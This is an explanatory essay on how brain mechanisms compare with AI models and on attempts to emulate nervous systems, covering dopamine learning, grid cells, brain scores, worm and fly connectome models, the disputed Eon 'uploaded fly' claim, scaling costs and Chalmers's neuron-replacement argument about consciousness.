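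In the Northwestern test, signals passed from the device to the tissue. *Memristive synapses connect brain and silicon spiking neurons* demonstrated links in both directions, using *memristors*, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. *Organic Transistor-Based Neuromorphic Electronics and Their Recent Applications* describes an experiment in which researchers used a similar component to join two unconnected neurons in a slice of rat cortex. At first, spikes in one cell produced only a weak response in the other. Repeated use lowered the component's resistance, and once it had fallen by about half, the second cell fired reliably.

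That reproduces one feature of a synapse, its strengthening with use. *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces* notes that such devices still lack other key features. None of these experiments answers Rosa Cao's objection that a neuron does much more than send the right spikes.

### How to tell a shared mechanism from a shared output

*Artificial transneurons emulate neuronal activity in different areas of brain cortex* found that memristor-based neurons could match the firing patterns of several kinds of neuron in a monkey's cortex. The artificial and biological neurons produce these patterns through different physical processes. It is harder to determine whether they follow the same procedure.

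Bubble sort and merge sort both normally turn the list 4, 2, 3, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 4. If a fault makes each program treat 4 and 2 as correctly ordered the first time it compares them, bubble sort still produces 1, 2, 3, 4, because it keeps making passes until it finds nothing to swap and corrects the mistake on the next pass. Merge sort never compares that pair again, so it produces 1, 3, 4, 2. The fault reveals a difference between the programs that their normal results don't show.

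To test whether a machine shares a brain's mechanism, researchers have to match up the parts of the two systems, disturb corresponding parts and check whether the same changes follow. A correlation between their undisturbed activity can suggest which parts to match, but it cannot show that those parts have the same function. *Decoding Naturalistic Episodic Memory with Artificial Intelligence and Brain-Machine Interface* makes this point about memory research, where activity that accompanies a new memory may not be what creates it. Researchers found stronger evidence in rodents by reactivating neurons that had been active in a particular place while giving the animal an unpleasant stimulus, which created a fear memory.

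### Dopamine and reward learning

Computer scientists developed *temporal-difference learning* in the 1980s as a way for a program to learn to predict rewards. In the 1990s neuroscientists noticed that some dopamine neurons behave like the program's error signal, which is

δ = r + γV′ − V

Here V is the reward the program predicted, r is the reward it just received, V′ is the future reward it now predicts, and γ slightly discounts later rewards.

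Suppose a tone always comes just before a reward worth 1, and the program corrects half of each error. The tone's predicted value starts at 0, so the first reward produces an error of 1 and raises that value to 0.5. The next two rewards produce errors of 0.5 and 0.25. The program cannot predict when the tone will come, so the tone also produces an error equal to its predicted value, which is 0, 0.5 and 0.75 on the first three trials. If the fourth reward fails to arrive, the error is −0.875. Dopamine neurons likewise respond to an unexpected reward, shift their response to the cue as the animal learns, and pause when an expected reward does not come.

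A later version from AI research, *distributional* reinforcement learning, predicts the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 1 or 9. A unit that gives equal weight to positive errors (more reward than predicted) and negative errors (less than predicted) ends up predicting 5. One that weights positive errors three times as heavily settles at 7, and one that does the reverse settles at 3. A reward of 6 then produces a negative error in the optimistic unit and a positive error in the pessimistic one.

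Will Dabney and colleagues tested this idea in 2020 on recordings from dopamine neurons in mice. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises the results: the neurons differed in how large a reward had to be to register as better than expected and in how they weighted good and bad surprises, and these two differences were correlated as the theory predicts. The researchers could also work out the range of rewards from the neurons' activity. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* found similar diversity in single neurons in the cortex of primates. The match is impressive because engineers had developed the method to make programs learn better, without fitting it to these cells.

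It is still uncertain whether dopamine neurons carry out temporal-difference learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained mice to expect sugar water after a tone. One group had one minute between trials and the other had ten.

| | One minute apart | Ten minutes apart |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per day | 50 | 6 |
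| Trials before dopamine responded to the tone | 36 | 3.6 |
| Trials before the mice licked in anticipation | 94 | 8.8 |

Both groups needed about an hour and a half of training, so nine out of ten rewards made no difference to the first group's progress. A program with a fixed learning rate would have needed the same number of trials on both schedules. A programmer could set the rate in proportion to the interval, but the standard theory gives no reason to do so. Burke and colleagues instead explain the result by proposing that each reward prompts the animal to look back for what preceded it.

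*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends the backward-looking account against an experiment whose researchers favoured prediction. On the other side, in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) replaced natural rewards with direct stimulation of dopamine axons to examine how the circuit computes the error. Because both learning procedures can reproduce many of the same dopamine signals, such interventions are more likely to settle the dispute than finding further resemblances.

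### Grid cells in networks that learn to navigate

A *grid cell* fires when an animal stands at any corner of a triangular grid covering the ground. Many neuroscientists think these cells help with *path integration*, which means tracking one's position from one's speed and direction.

In 2008 Yoram Burak and Ila Fiete showed how a circuit could do this, in *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells*. They designed the connections by hand so that activity settled into a regular pattern. Neurons that responded to movement in a particular direction then shifted the pattern as the animal moved. The model tracked position accurately, and they proposed experiments to test whether rats use the same mechanism.

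Ten years later Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to track its position and found that some of its units had developed grid-like responses that nobody had designed. An artificial agent with this network could navigate to goals and take shortcuts. Evolution and machine learning seemed to have reached the same solution because the task required it.

In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged that conclusion in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained networks with many different settings and found that most learned to track position, but grid-like units appeared only under particular design choices, notably how the training signal represented location. If most networks can do the task without grid-like units, the task alone does not explain why some have them.

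Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, also obtained grid-like units only with suitable training settings. They found such units in networks doing non-spatial tasks too, and took this as a sign that grids are an effective code in general. The finding also means that a grid-like unit is poor evidence that a network navigates as a rat does.

*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) gives a more favourable account of the later models. Networks that only have to encode position efficiently can form triangular grids, but the grids of different units point in different directions. Adding path integration aligns them, as in a group of real grid cells. However, no one has yet reported a trained network that tracks position with the direction-sensitive grid cells that Burak and Fiete's mechanism needs. The obvious test is to silence these units.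 In the hand-built model, the pattern would stop following the animal's movements, whereas a network that works differently might still follow them.

### Can brains learn by backpropagation?

Engineers train most artificial networks, including those with grid-like units, by *backpropagation*, which works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. In 1989 Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, objected that brains are unlikely to learn this way because detailed error signals would have to travel backwards through the network, while axons carry signals forwards.

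A separate set of fibres could carry the errors back, but their strengths would have to match those of the forward connections. Suppose a neuron influences an output through a connection of strength 3, and the output is too high by 2. Backpropagation assigns the neuron an error of 3 × 2 = 6. To deliver that error, the return fibre would also need a strength of 3, and no obvious mechanism would give it that value.

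Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found in 2016 that the return connections don't need to match the forward ones. With a fixed random strength of 1, the neuron in the example would receive an error of 2 instead of 6 and would still change in the right direction. If the random strength has the wrong sign, the early corrections are wrong, but the forward connections tend to align with the return ones as the network learns. Sergey Bartunov and colleagues reported in 2018 that this method and several similar ones did much worse than backpropagation on difficult image recognition tasks.

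Other researchers have proposed that dendrites separate error signals from ordinary input, or that neurons settle into a state that lets each synapse compute its own correction. Hinton's forward-forward algorithm avoids the backward pass by using two forward passes, one with real data and one with false data. These proposals show that Crick's objection does not rule out everything that resembles backpropagation, but nobody has established which, if any, the brain uses.

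Crick's objection also concerns how a network learns, which is separate from how it works afterwards. Two people can learn the same sorting procedure, one from a book and the other by trial and error. A network could likewise acquire a brain-like circuit by a method the brain does not use, although it would then not replicate the brain's learning mechanism.

### Language models and brain recordings

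Researchers have also compared language models with brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews 25 recent studies, 22 of which use an *encoding model*. People read or listen to a text in a scanner, and the researchers give the same text to a language model. The researchers then fit a weighted sum of the model's internal activity to the responses in each part of the brain, and test the fit on new text. The correlation between predicted and actual responses is the *brain score*.

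*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) applies this method to models that specialise in different kinds of thinking, comparing them with brain regions associated with six of these kinds. Using recordings from groups of 3, 49 and 10 people, it reports that specialised models match the corresponding regions better. This result is more informative than a good score across the whole brain, because a feature that predicted every region equally well could not produce it.

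But a brain score is a correlation. Long sentences might produce stronger responses in both a reader's brain and a language model, so one could predict the other even if they processed the meaning differently. Nima Hadidi and colleagues argued in 2025 that fragile methods and overlooked confounds of this sort had created illusions of alignment. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) also warns that, without strict controls, people may take a good score as evidence that a model is organised like the brain's language system. It proposes tests that include checking whether the relations between brain regions reappear in the model and comparing the model's match to a human brain with the match between one human brain and another.

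*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) made this kind of comparison with models of vision. Each visual area in one person's brain resembles some of another person's visual areas more than others, which gives it a characteristic pattern of high and low scores. Models with nearly the same overall score had different patterns, so the usual score could not show which models were organised more like a brain.

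*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) went further and altered the models. The researchers trained one version of a language model to predict brain activity badly and another to keep its match with the brain. When they tested BERT with brain recordings of people reading *Harry Potter*, the first version's brain score fell significantly for six participants, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how well they predicted missing words. BERT therefore did not need everything the brain score measured for that task, although other language abilities could still have suffered.

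The experiment disturbed only the model. A fuller test would also involve people who have had strokes. Researchers would disable the model's units that best predict activity in a particular language area, then check whether the model makes the same mistakes as patients with damage there. If the model lost grammar but the patients lost nouns, a high brain score would be no reason to think that the two worked alike.

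## Attempts to rebuild whole nervous systems

Rebuilding a whole nervous system requires getting all of its mechanisms to work together, whereas a chip that replaces one connection in a rat's hippocampus operates within an otherwise working brain. Researchers record what living neurons do, map how they connect, and build a model to compare with the animal. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on this.

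### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, which was too little for the task, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. They combined images of five animals, so their map does not describe any single worm. Researchers have since mapped about ten individuals and found that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

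Recording neural activity is difficult because the worm bends as it moves. One of the largest sets of recordings covers about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 freely moving worms, with about 16 minutes of recording per worm at fewer than two images per second.

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the worm C. elegans from its ion channels up to its moving body. The team had a map of the connections between the worm's neurons but few measurements of how individual neurons respond, so they filled the gaps with values from other species. The simulated neurons drove the muscles but received no feedback from the body. The virtual worm could crawl, but it could not follow a chemical trail, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn.

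A 2024 model called BAAIWorm added the missing feedback. It has 136 neurons, each with branches and up to 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. It zigzags towards food as a real worm does. Its builders adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons' activity were much the same as in recordings, so that resemblance is not an independent test of the model. When they removed the neurons' branches or the connections between cells, the simulated worm moved forward less well, which suggests that the modelled structure contributes to its movement. But the model leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons. When Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, no worm simulation included neuropeptides, which carry many of the signals missing from the wiring map.

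Another group trained artificial networks to predict a worm's neural activity from its recent activity, without using its wiring. With recordings from 284 worms, the networks could predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. Each doubling of the data divided the error by about 1.57. If that trend continued, predicting nine times as far ahead would take about 30 times as much data, or roughly 8,400 worms. Worms are cheap to breed, so collecting that much data is feasible, but the networks would still only simulate the worm's neural activity rather than emulate its nervous system.

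Sceptics often point out that scientists have had the worm's connectome for forty years and still cannot emulate the worm. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student trying to build digital brains of small animals, draws the narrower conclusion that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information. That seems right. For most of those forty years, researchers had little besides the wiring. They could not activate chosen worm neurons with light until 2005, and they still have not measured how most of the neurons respond to their inputs.

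### The fly

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. When researchers first traced neurons through images of this brain in 2018, they needed about 11 hours per neuron. At that rate, one person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed nearly 800 years to trace the whole brain. Software later did most of the tracing, and correcting its mistakes took people about 19 minutes per neuron.

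*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) turned this map into a working model of about 127,400 point neurons. Between incoming spikes, each neuron's voltage gradually returns towards its resting level. The strength of a connection depends only on the number of synapses, so 20 synapses have four times the effect of five. A connection is excitatory or inhibitory depending on which neurotransmitter the sending neuron probably uses.

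The only number left to adjust was the strength of a single synapse. The team set it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made MN9, a motor neuron that extends the mouthparts, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model has no direct electrical connections between cells and almost no neuromodulation, and its neurons do not fire until something stimulates them.

Even so, 91% of the model's 164 predictions agreed with experiments. The predictions mainly concerned two well-studied circuits, one for feeding and one for cleaning the antennae. The researchers compared the model's activity with recordings, and they silenced or activated particular neurons in living flies to see whether the behaviour changed as the model predicted.

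The 91% is therefore the share of 164 predictions that were correct, not the proportion of a fly's behaviour that the model reproduces. How impressive it is also depends on how easy the predictions were. If 80% of the neurons tested had no effect on feeding, a model that always predicted "no effect" would score 80%. But nobody could fit 164 results by adjusting a single number, and the model also revealed that taste neurons called Ir94e inhibit feeding, which was not known before. This is good evidence that wiring and point neurons capture much of how these two circuits work.

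Wiring predicted much more in the fly than in the worm partly because the experiments tested different things. Randi and colleagues tested how well the worm's wiring predicted the size of responses across thousands of pairs of neurons. Predicting those sizes is much harder than predicting whether a fly neuron helps to trigger feeding. The worm also relies unusually heavily on signals outside its synapses.

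The FlyWire map stops at the neck, but the circuits that move the legs are in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Rachel Wilson, a neurobiologist quoted in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior*, compared such maps to "a brain in a vat". She helped produce a map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that includes the nerve cord.

In September another consortium published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the map covers 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, or about half an hour per neuron. About 12% of the neurons in the male's brain are wired differently from the female's, so a model of one sex would not work for the other.

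### The "uploaded" fly

In early March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae when dust settles on them, then walks on and eats. Beside it, a cloud of flickering dots represents its brain.

On 8 March, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". Uploading an animal normally means copying its mind into a computer so that the copy would act as the original would in any situation. The 91% figure matches the score of the 2024 brain model, which had no body. Human Progress reposted a launch text that gave a figure of 95% for the same kind of model. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study, is now Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the report by Zanichelli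 and colleagues.

Two days later the company explained its method in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had joined the 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual body that other researchers had built from X-ray scans of a fly. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar activates taste neurons, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
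2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads from them.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Two types steer, another sets the walking speed, others start grooming, and MN9 starts feeding.
4. Controllers in the body model turn these commands into movements, which change what the fly senses next.

Engineers had already trained the walking controllers to imitate real flies. The brain model could send commands to go forward or turn left, but it did not coordinate the six legs. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, while Eon used only a few and manually set how strongly each would affect the body. The company called the activity from a separate model of the visual system "decorative" because it barely affected what the simulated fly did.

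Eon compared this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. That is a reasonable way to build a demonstration, but a car still moves like a car with a different driver, so realistic walking reveals little about the brain model.

The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argued in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the body's controllers could turn even random signals into something that looked like fly behaviour. It said a proper test has to compare activity inside the model with activity inside a fly. For example, a test could check whether the model keeps track of its heading as a fly's brain does. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, wrote that he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes him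 calling this his "most important (unheeded) advice".

Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, said that any random network connected to the virtual body in this way might produce a walking fly. He added that nobody could tell whether Eon's model did better, because the company had not published the details. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had released the code for the brain model, which was already public, but not for the new part, the link to the body. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu accepts that the fly is not a full copy and says he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg has replied that there are different levels of uploading.

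In its technical account, the company acknowledged that the model has no hunger, hormones or learning, and that the work does not prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's behaviour. This contradicts any ordinary reading of the announcement two days earlier.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) showed how little a realistic walk can prove. The researchers gave a virtual fly the connectome of a worm.

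The fly's body had 148 sensors, which measured the angles and movements of its legs and body. The researchers fed these signals through random connections to the 82 sensory neurons in a model of the worm's 302 neurons. Activity then spread through the model, and an artificial network called a decoder converted the activity of the motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's legs. The researchers trained only the decoder, using *deep reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. The decoder earned rewards when the body moved like a real fly.

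The hybrid walked very realistically. Yet worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing about either animal from the model. The decoder had learned to produce the walking, and the worm's connectome only supplied it with sufficiently rich activity.

An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. Suppose a virtual fly learns to walk 99% of the time with an accurate connectome and 98% of the time with a nonsensical one. Seeing a virtual fly learn to walk then multiplies the odds that its connectome is accurate by 99/98, or about 1.01. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that researchers should ask whether a randomly connected network would produce the same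 behaviour.

Modellers can answer that question by shuffling the connections and running the model again. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* made this comparison for a network of 20,089 fly neurons at rest. In 2024 Lappalainen and colleagues, who built the visual model that Eon borrowed, produced much better evidence that the wiring matters. They trained the model to detect motion and found that its success depended strongly on having the right connections and the right pattern of excitation and inhibition.

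Brunton's team did not run this control. They wrote that a random network would do as well as the worm's, and a reviewer for the journal *eLife* asked them to show it. Another reviewer pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so their circuits might contain something useful for walking. Eon also used a different method, linking the brain to the body by hand-chosen rules instead of training a decoder on the brain's output. *The digital sphinx* therefore shows that a realistic walk is weak evidence of a connectome's contribution, but it does not show that Eon's connectome contributed nothing. Eon's connectome may well have helped to choose between walking, grooming and eating, since the 2024 model had already linked sugar to feeding and touch on the antennae to grooming. But a programmer could produce the same choices with a few written rules, and only a comparison with shuffled wiring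 would show how much the connectome added.

The sphinx does not undermine the 2024 brain model either, because researchers tested that model's predictions about particular neurons in living flies. A third reviewer asked how Brunton's team could have recognised a meaningless model if they had not built it to be meaningless. The best way to tell is probably to silence the same neurons in the model and in a real fly, and compare what changes. Brunton and colleagues are optimistic that someone will build a faithful virtual fly, provided its inputs and outputs match the animal's senses and muscles.

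### Mice and the Blue Brain Project

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. The largest volume of mouse brain that researchers have mapped in detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres.

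Researchers have recorded up to a million neurons in a mouse's cortex at once, but too slowly to see individual spikes in many of them. Stanford University's *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (2025) describes a model, trained on recordings of mice watching films, that predicts how tens of thousands of neurons in the visual cortex will respond to new images. These predictions are useful for planning experiments, but a model can predict responses without containing the circuits that produce them. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, mentions a different kind of model, which represents a column of the mouse's visual cortex with 230,000 neurons. Eon plans to emulate the whole mouse brain within two years, although no one has yet mapped it.

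The best-known attempt to simulate a mammal's brain in biological detail is the Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram launched in Switzerland in 2005. In 2009 Markram said a working model of the human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015 his team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. The neurons had realistic branches and ion channels, but nobody had mapped their connections, so an algorithm inferred them from the cells' shapes and from statistics. The simulation reproduced several experimental findings. The project ended in 2024 without having emulated the brain of a rat, a mouse or a human.

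One of the reviewers of *The digital sphinx* calls Blue Brain a failure and cites it as a warning that adding biological detail may not bring understanding. The project did fall short of Markram's forecast, but this is poor evidence that emulation is impossible, because the team had to guess the wiring. The failure is better evidence against building first and measuring later, since researchers can't tell from a wrong result which of a model's thousands of guessed quantities to correct.

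Supercomputers have also run networks with nearly as many neurons as a human brain. These runs tested the hardware, using simplified neurons and no map of a human brain. They show that a machine can update that many neurons, but they don't show that the simulated neurons do anything a brain does.

### Stanford's digital brain

The largest volume of human brain mapped in detail is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and comes from the temporal cortex. Researchers identified about 16,000 neurons in it and have fully checked 104 of them.

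Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced a different approach on 2 November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the institute plans to scan roughly 100 people over five years, for about 14,000 hours in total or 140 hours per person, and to train an AI model on the results. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

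The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments, each of which will add another area of mental life to the model. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The researchers record each person with a powerful MRI scanner, which measures blood flow and oxygen, and separately with magnetic sensors that follow faster changes.

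Neither method can pick out single neurons. A point in an MRI image that covers a cubic millimetre of cortex combines the activity of about 16,000 neurons, judging by the mapped sample. Blood flow also takes seconds to respond, while a spike lasts about a millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues give such methods little space in their report because they lack the detail that emulation requires. Stanford's model could therefore be an excellent simulation of how human brains respond to films and conversation, and might help doctors, but it could not be an emulation.

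The Transmitter notes that questions remain about the project's feasibility and scientific usefulness. Its later article *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain responses will help anyone understand how brains work. The same disagreement arises over brain scores for language models.

The term "digital twin" may also be too strong. In the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*, the AI researcher Ruohan Zhang says that a twin must represent one particular person and keep receiving new data from that person's brain. A model trained on 100 people would still need fitting to an individual.

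### What a human emulation would take

Zanichelli and colleagues have gathered figures on how far researchers have got with five animals. The storage estimates assume images made up of cubes 10 nanometres wide, each taking up two bytes. The zebrafish estimate is based on the size of its brain.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | Storage for the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
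| Worm | 300 | All | About 50% | 4 to 12 terabytes |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | All imaged, with checking under way in 2025 | About 80% | 160 terabytes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Tens of thousands | 80 terabytes |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1% | 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples, in patients | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2 to 2.8 billion terabytes) |

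The recording figures are less impressive than they look because most come from methods that take one to 30 images a second, which is too slow to catch single spikes. Nobody has recorded every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain.

Storage is expensive but manageable. At an assumed $15 per terabyte, disks for the images of one human brain would cost $30 billion to $42 billion. The best compression methods shrink such images by a factor of up to 128, which would cut the cost to around $300 million. The web edition of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues gives storage figures half as large, as if each point took up one byte.

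It also estimates that a human-scale model would need 10¹⁹ operations a second, or 10 exaflops, and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. A leading AI chip holds 288 gigabytes, so storing the model would take roughly 3,500 to 10,400 chips. AI companies already run clusters that large. The chips would also have to exchange spikes quickly enough, and the researchers regard memory and the links between chips as tighter limits than computing speed.

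The estimate of 10 exaflops is very rough. It allows about 116 million calculations per second for each of 86 billion neurons, while the full report assumes between 0.3 and 4 million for the mouse. Applying the mouse figures to a human brain would reduce the total to between 0.03 and 0.34 exaflops, but using seven-layer copies of every neuron would raise it far above 10.

Mapping the wiring is a bigger obstacle than running the model. The original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on zebrafish larvae has brought this down to about $100. At that price, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. To map a human brain for $100 billion, the cost would have to fall another 86-fold, to about $1.16 per neuron. It has fallen 165-fold since the first worm map. Human neurons are also much larger than a fish larva's and have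 more complicated shapes, which makes them harder to trace.

Most of that fall would have to come from automation. If people spent 19 minutes checking each neuron, as they did for the fly, a human brain would take more than 13 million working years. At wages of $30 an hour, $1.16 per neuron would pay for just over two minutes of checking, with nothing left for the microscopes. Recent AI tools make at most about a tenth as many errors as earlier ones, so people have less to correct.

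### Principle, data or money

None of these projects has failed for a reason that suggests nervous systems do something no computer could calculate. The models lack things that researchers know about but have not measured, such as the effects of neuropeptides and the responses of most individual neurons. The attempts so far therefore do not support the claim that emulation is strictly impossible. They do not refute it either, because nobody has yet built a model with all the known ingredients and tested whether it works.

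These attempts do support two more modest objections. The first is that wiring alone is not enough. The worm shows this clearly, and the success of the fly model qualifies it but does not overturn it. The second is Chirimuuta's argument about feasibility, at least for human brains at present costs.

The main obstacle to emulating the worm is a lack of data, since an ordinary computer can run the model. In 2023, researchers proposed measuring how every neuron responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. If a model built from such measurements and the worm's chemistry still could not predict how a worm reacts to something new, people who think computers must miss something would have their first real evidence from an emulation.

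Modeling the fly also requires data, but its wiring may reduce how much. The fly has about 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, far too many to test, but only about 0.01% of them share a synapse. If only those pairs influence each other directly, researchers would need to measure only about two million. The neuropeptide signals in the worm give reason to doubt that assumption.

Money becomes a serious obstacle to rebuilding a mouse or human brain, but more funding would not solve every problem. Microscopes can image a dead brain over several years, whereas the activity of a living brain has to be recorded as it happens, through tissue that scatters light. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose to learn in small animals how a neuron's shape, connections and molecules determine its behaviour,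 and then to apply those rules to maps of larger brains. The Carboncopies Foundation similarly thinks the main difficulty now includes turning data into working models and testing them, not just collecting it. If the rules that hold in a fly do not hold in the human cortex, modellers would have to guess how human neurons behave, even with a perfect map of the brain.

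## Whether a working copy would be conscious

Suppose researchers obtain the missing data and emulate a woman's brain so well that the emulation recognises her friends, jokes as she does and complains of her headaches. Someone could accept that the machine runs every mechanism in her brain and still deny that it feels pain. Researchers judge a replica by what it does, such as which neurons fire and what it remembers. But a headache also feels like something, and no test of what a system does measures that feeling directly.

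People who deny that a working copy of a brain would feel anything usually reject computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth points out that a program on an ordinary computer could be conscious only if that view is true and silicon can perform the right computation. *Substrate flexibility* is the claim that mental states can occur in some materials besides living tissue, though perhaps not in all. Computational functionalism implies some substrate flexibility, but a theory can accept substrate flexibility and still reject computational functionalism. McFadden's electromagnetic theory, for example, would allow a conscious metal device but not a conscious program.

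### Replacing neurons one at a time

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) gives the best-known argument that a working copy would be conscious. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. Chalmers defends the principle that two systems with the same *functional organisation* have the same experiences. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states and any inputs determine what happens next. It leaves out what the parts are made of, but it must be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough.

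The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a person, with the same functional organisation, would feel nothing.
2. Surgeons could in principle turn the person into such a copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does exactly the same job.
3. Somewhere along the way, the person's experience would have to vanish suddenly or fade gradually.
4. It is implausible that it would vanish suddenly. Swapping a single neuron would then switch a whole field of experience on and off, and no known law of nature has jumps like that.
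5. If it faded, someone halfway through would see pale pink while sincerely describing a bright red shirt, because the chips preserve everything the person says and does. This person would be conscious, attentive and rational, yet wrong about almost everything they were experiencing.
6. That is implausible too, so the copy probably has the same experiences as the original person.

The argument depends most on step 5. Experience does fade when people fall asleep, but their abilities fade with it. Some blind people insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, whereas the person in step 5 reasons well. The philosopher John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realises in horror that he is going blind but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers answers that nothing in the brain could correspond to this horror,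 because the remaining neurons and the chips are doing what they would have done anyway.

A second argument is meant to show that the copy's experiences would also be the same kind as the person's. Suppose the copy saw blue where the person saw red, and that the two colours were, for illustration, 100 just-noticeable steps apart. If surgeons replaced the brain a tenth at a time, at least one of the ten operations would have to shift the colour by ten steps or more. They could install the chips for that tenth alongside the neurons, with a switch between the two. Each flip of the switch would noticeably change how red or blue an apple on the desk looked to the person, but they would notice nothing, because their thoughts would continue exactly as before. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading experience.

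The same reasoning has strange consequences. Tiny people could replace the neurons instead of chips, each following one neuron's rules. They could then combine their jobs until a single clerk does all the work and records the state of every neuron on paper. By Chalmers's argument, this system would be conscious, although the experiences would not be the clerk's. Many people would rather reject one of the argument's premises than accept this. Chalmers replies that it is just as surprising that 100 billion cells produce experience, so surprise is weak evidence against the conclusion.

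### Block and Godfrey-Smith reply

The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument is circular. If consciousness depends on the brain's material, replacing that material would change the person's experience even if their behaviour stayed the same. Seth adds that people do not always notice when their experience changes, so this person might not either.

Block seems to be right about this. The everyday evidence for step 5 comes from cases such as drowsiness, in which experience and abilities change together. Those cases cannot show what would happen if the material changed but the abilities stayed the same. The argument does show, however, that Block's side has to accept that a clear-headed person could be wrong about nearly everything they feel. Chalmers claims little more than this, since he offers the thought experiments as evidence of plausibility and not as proof.

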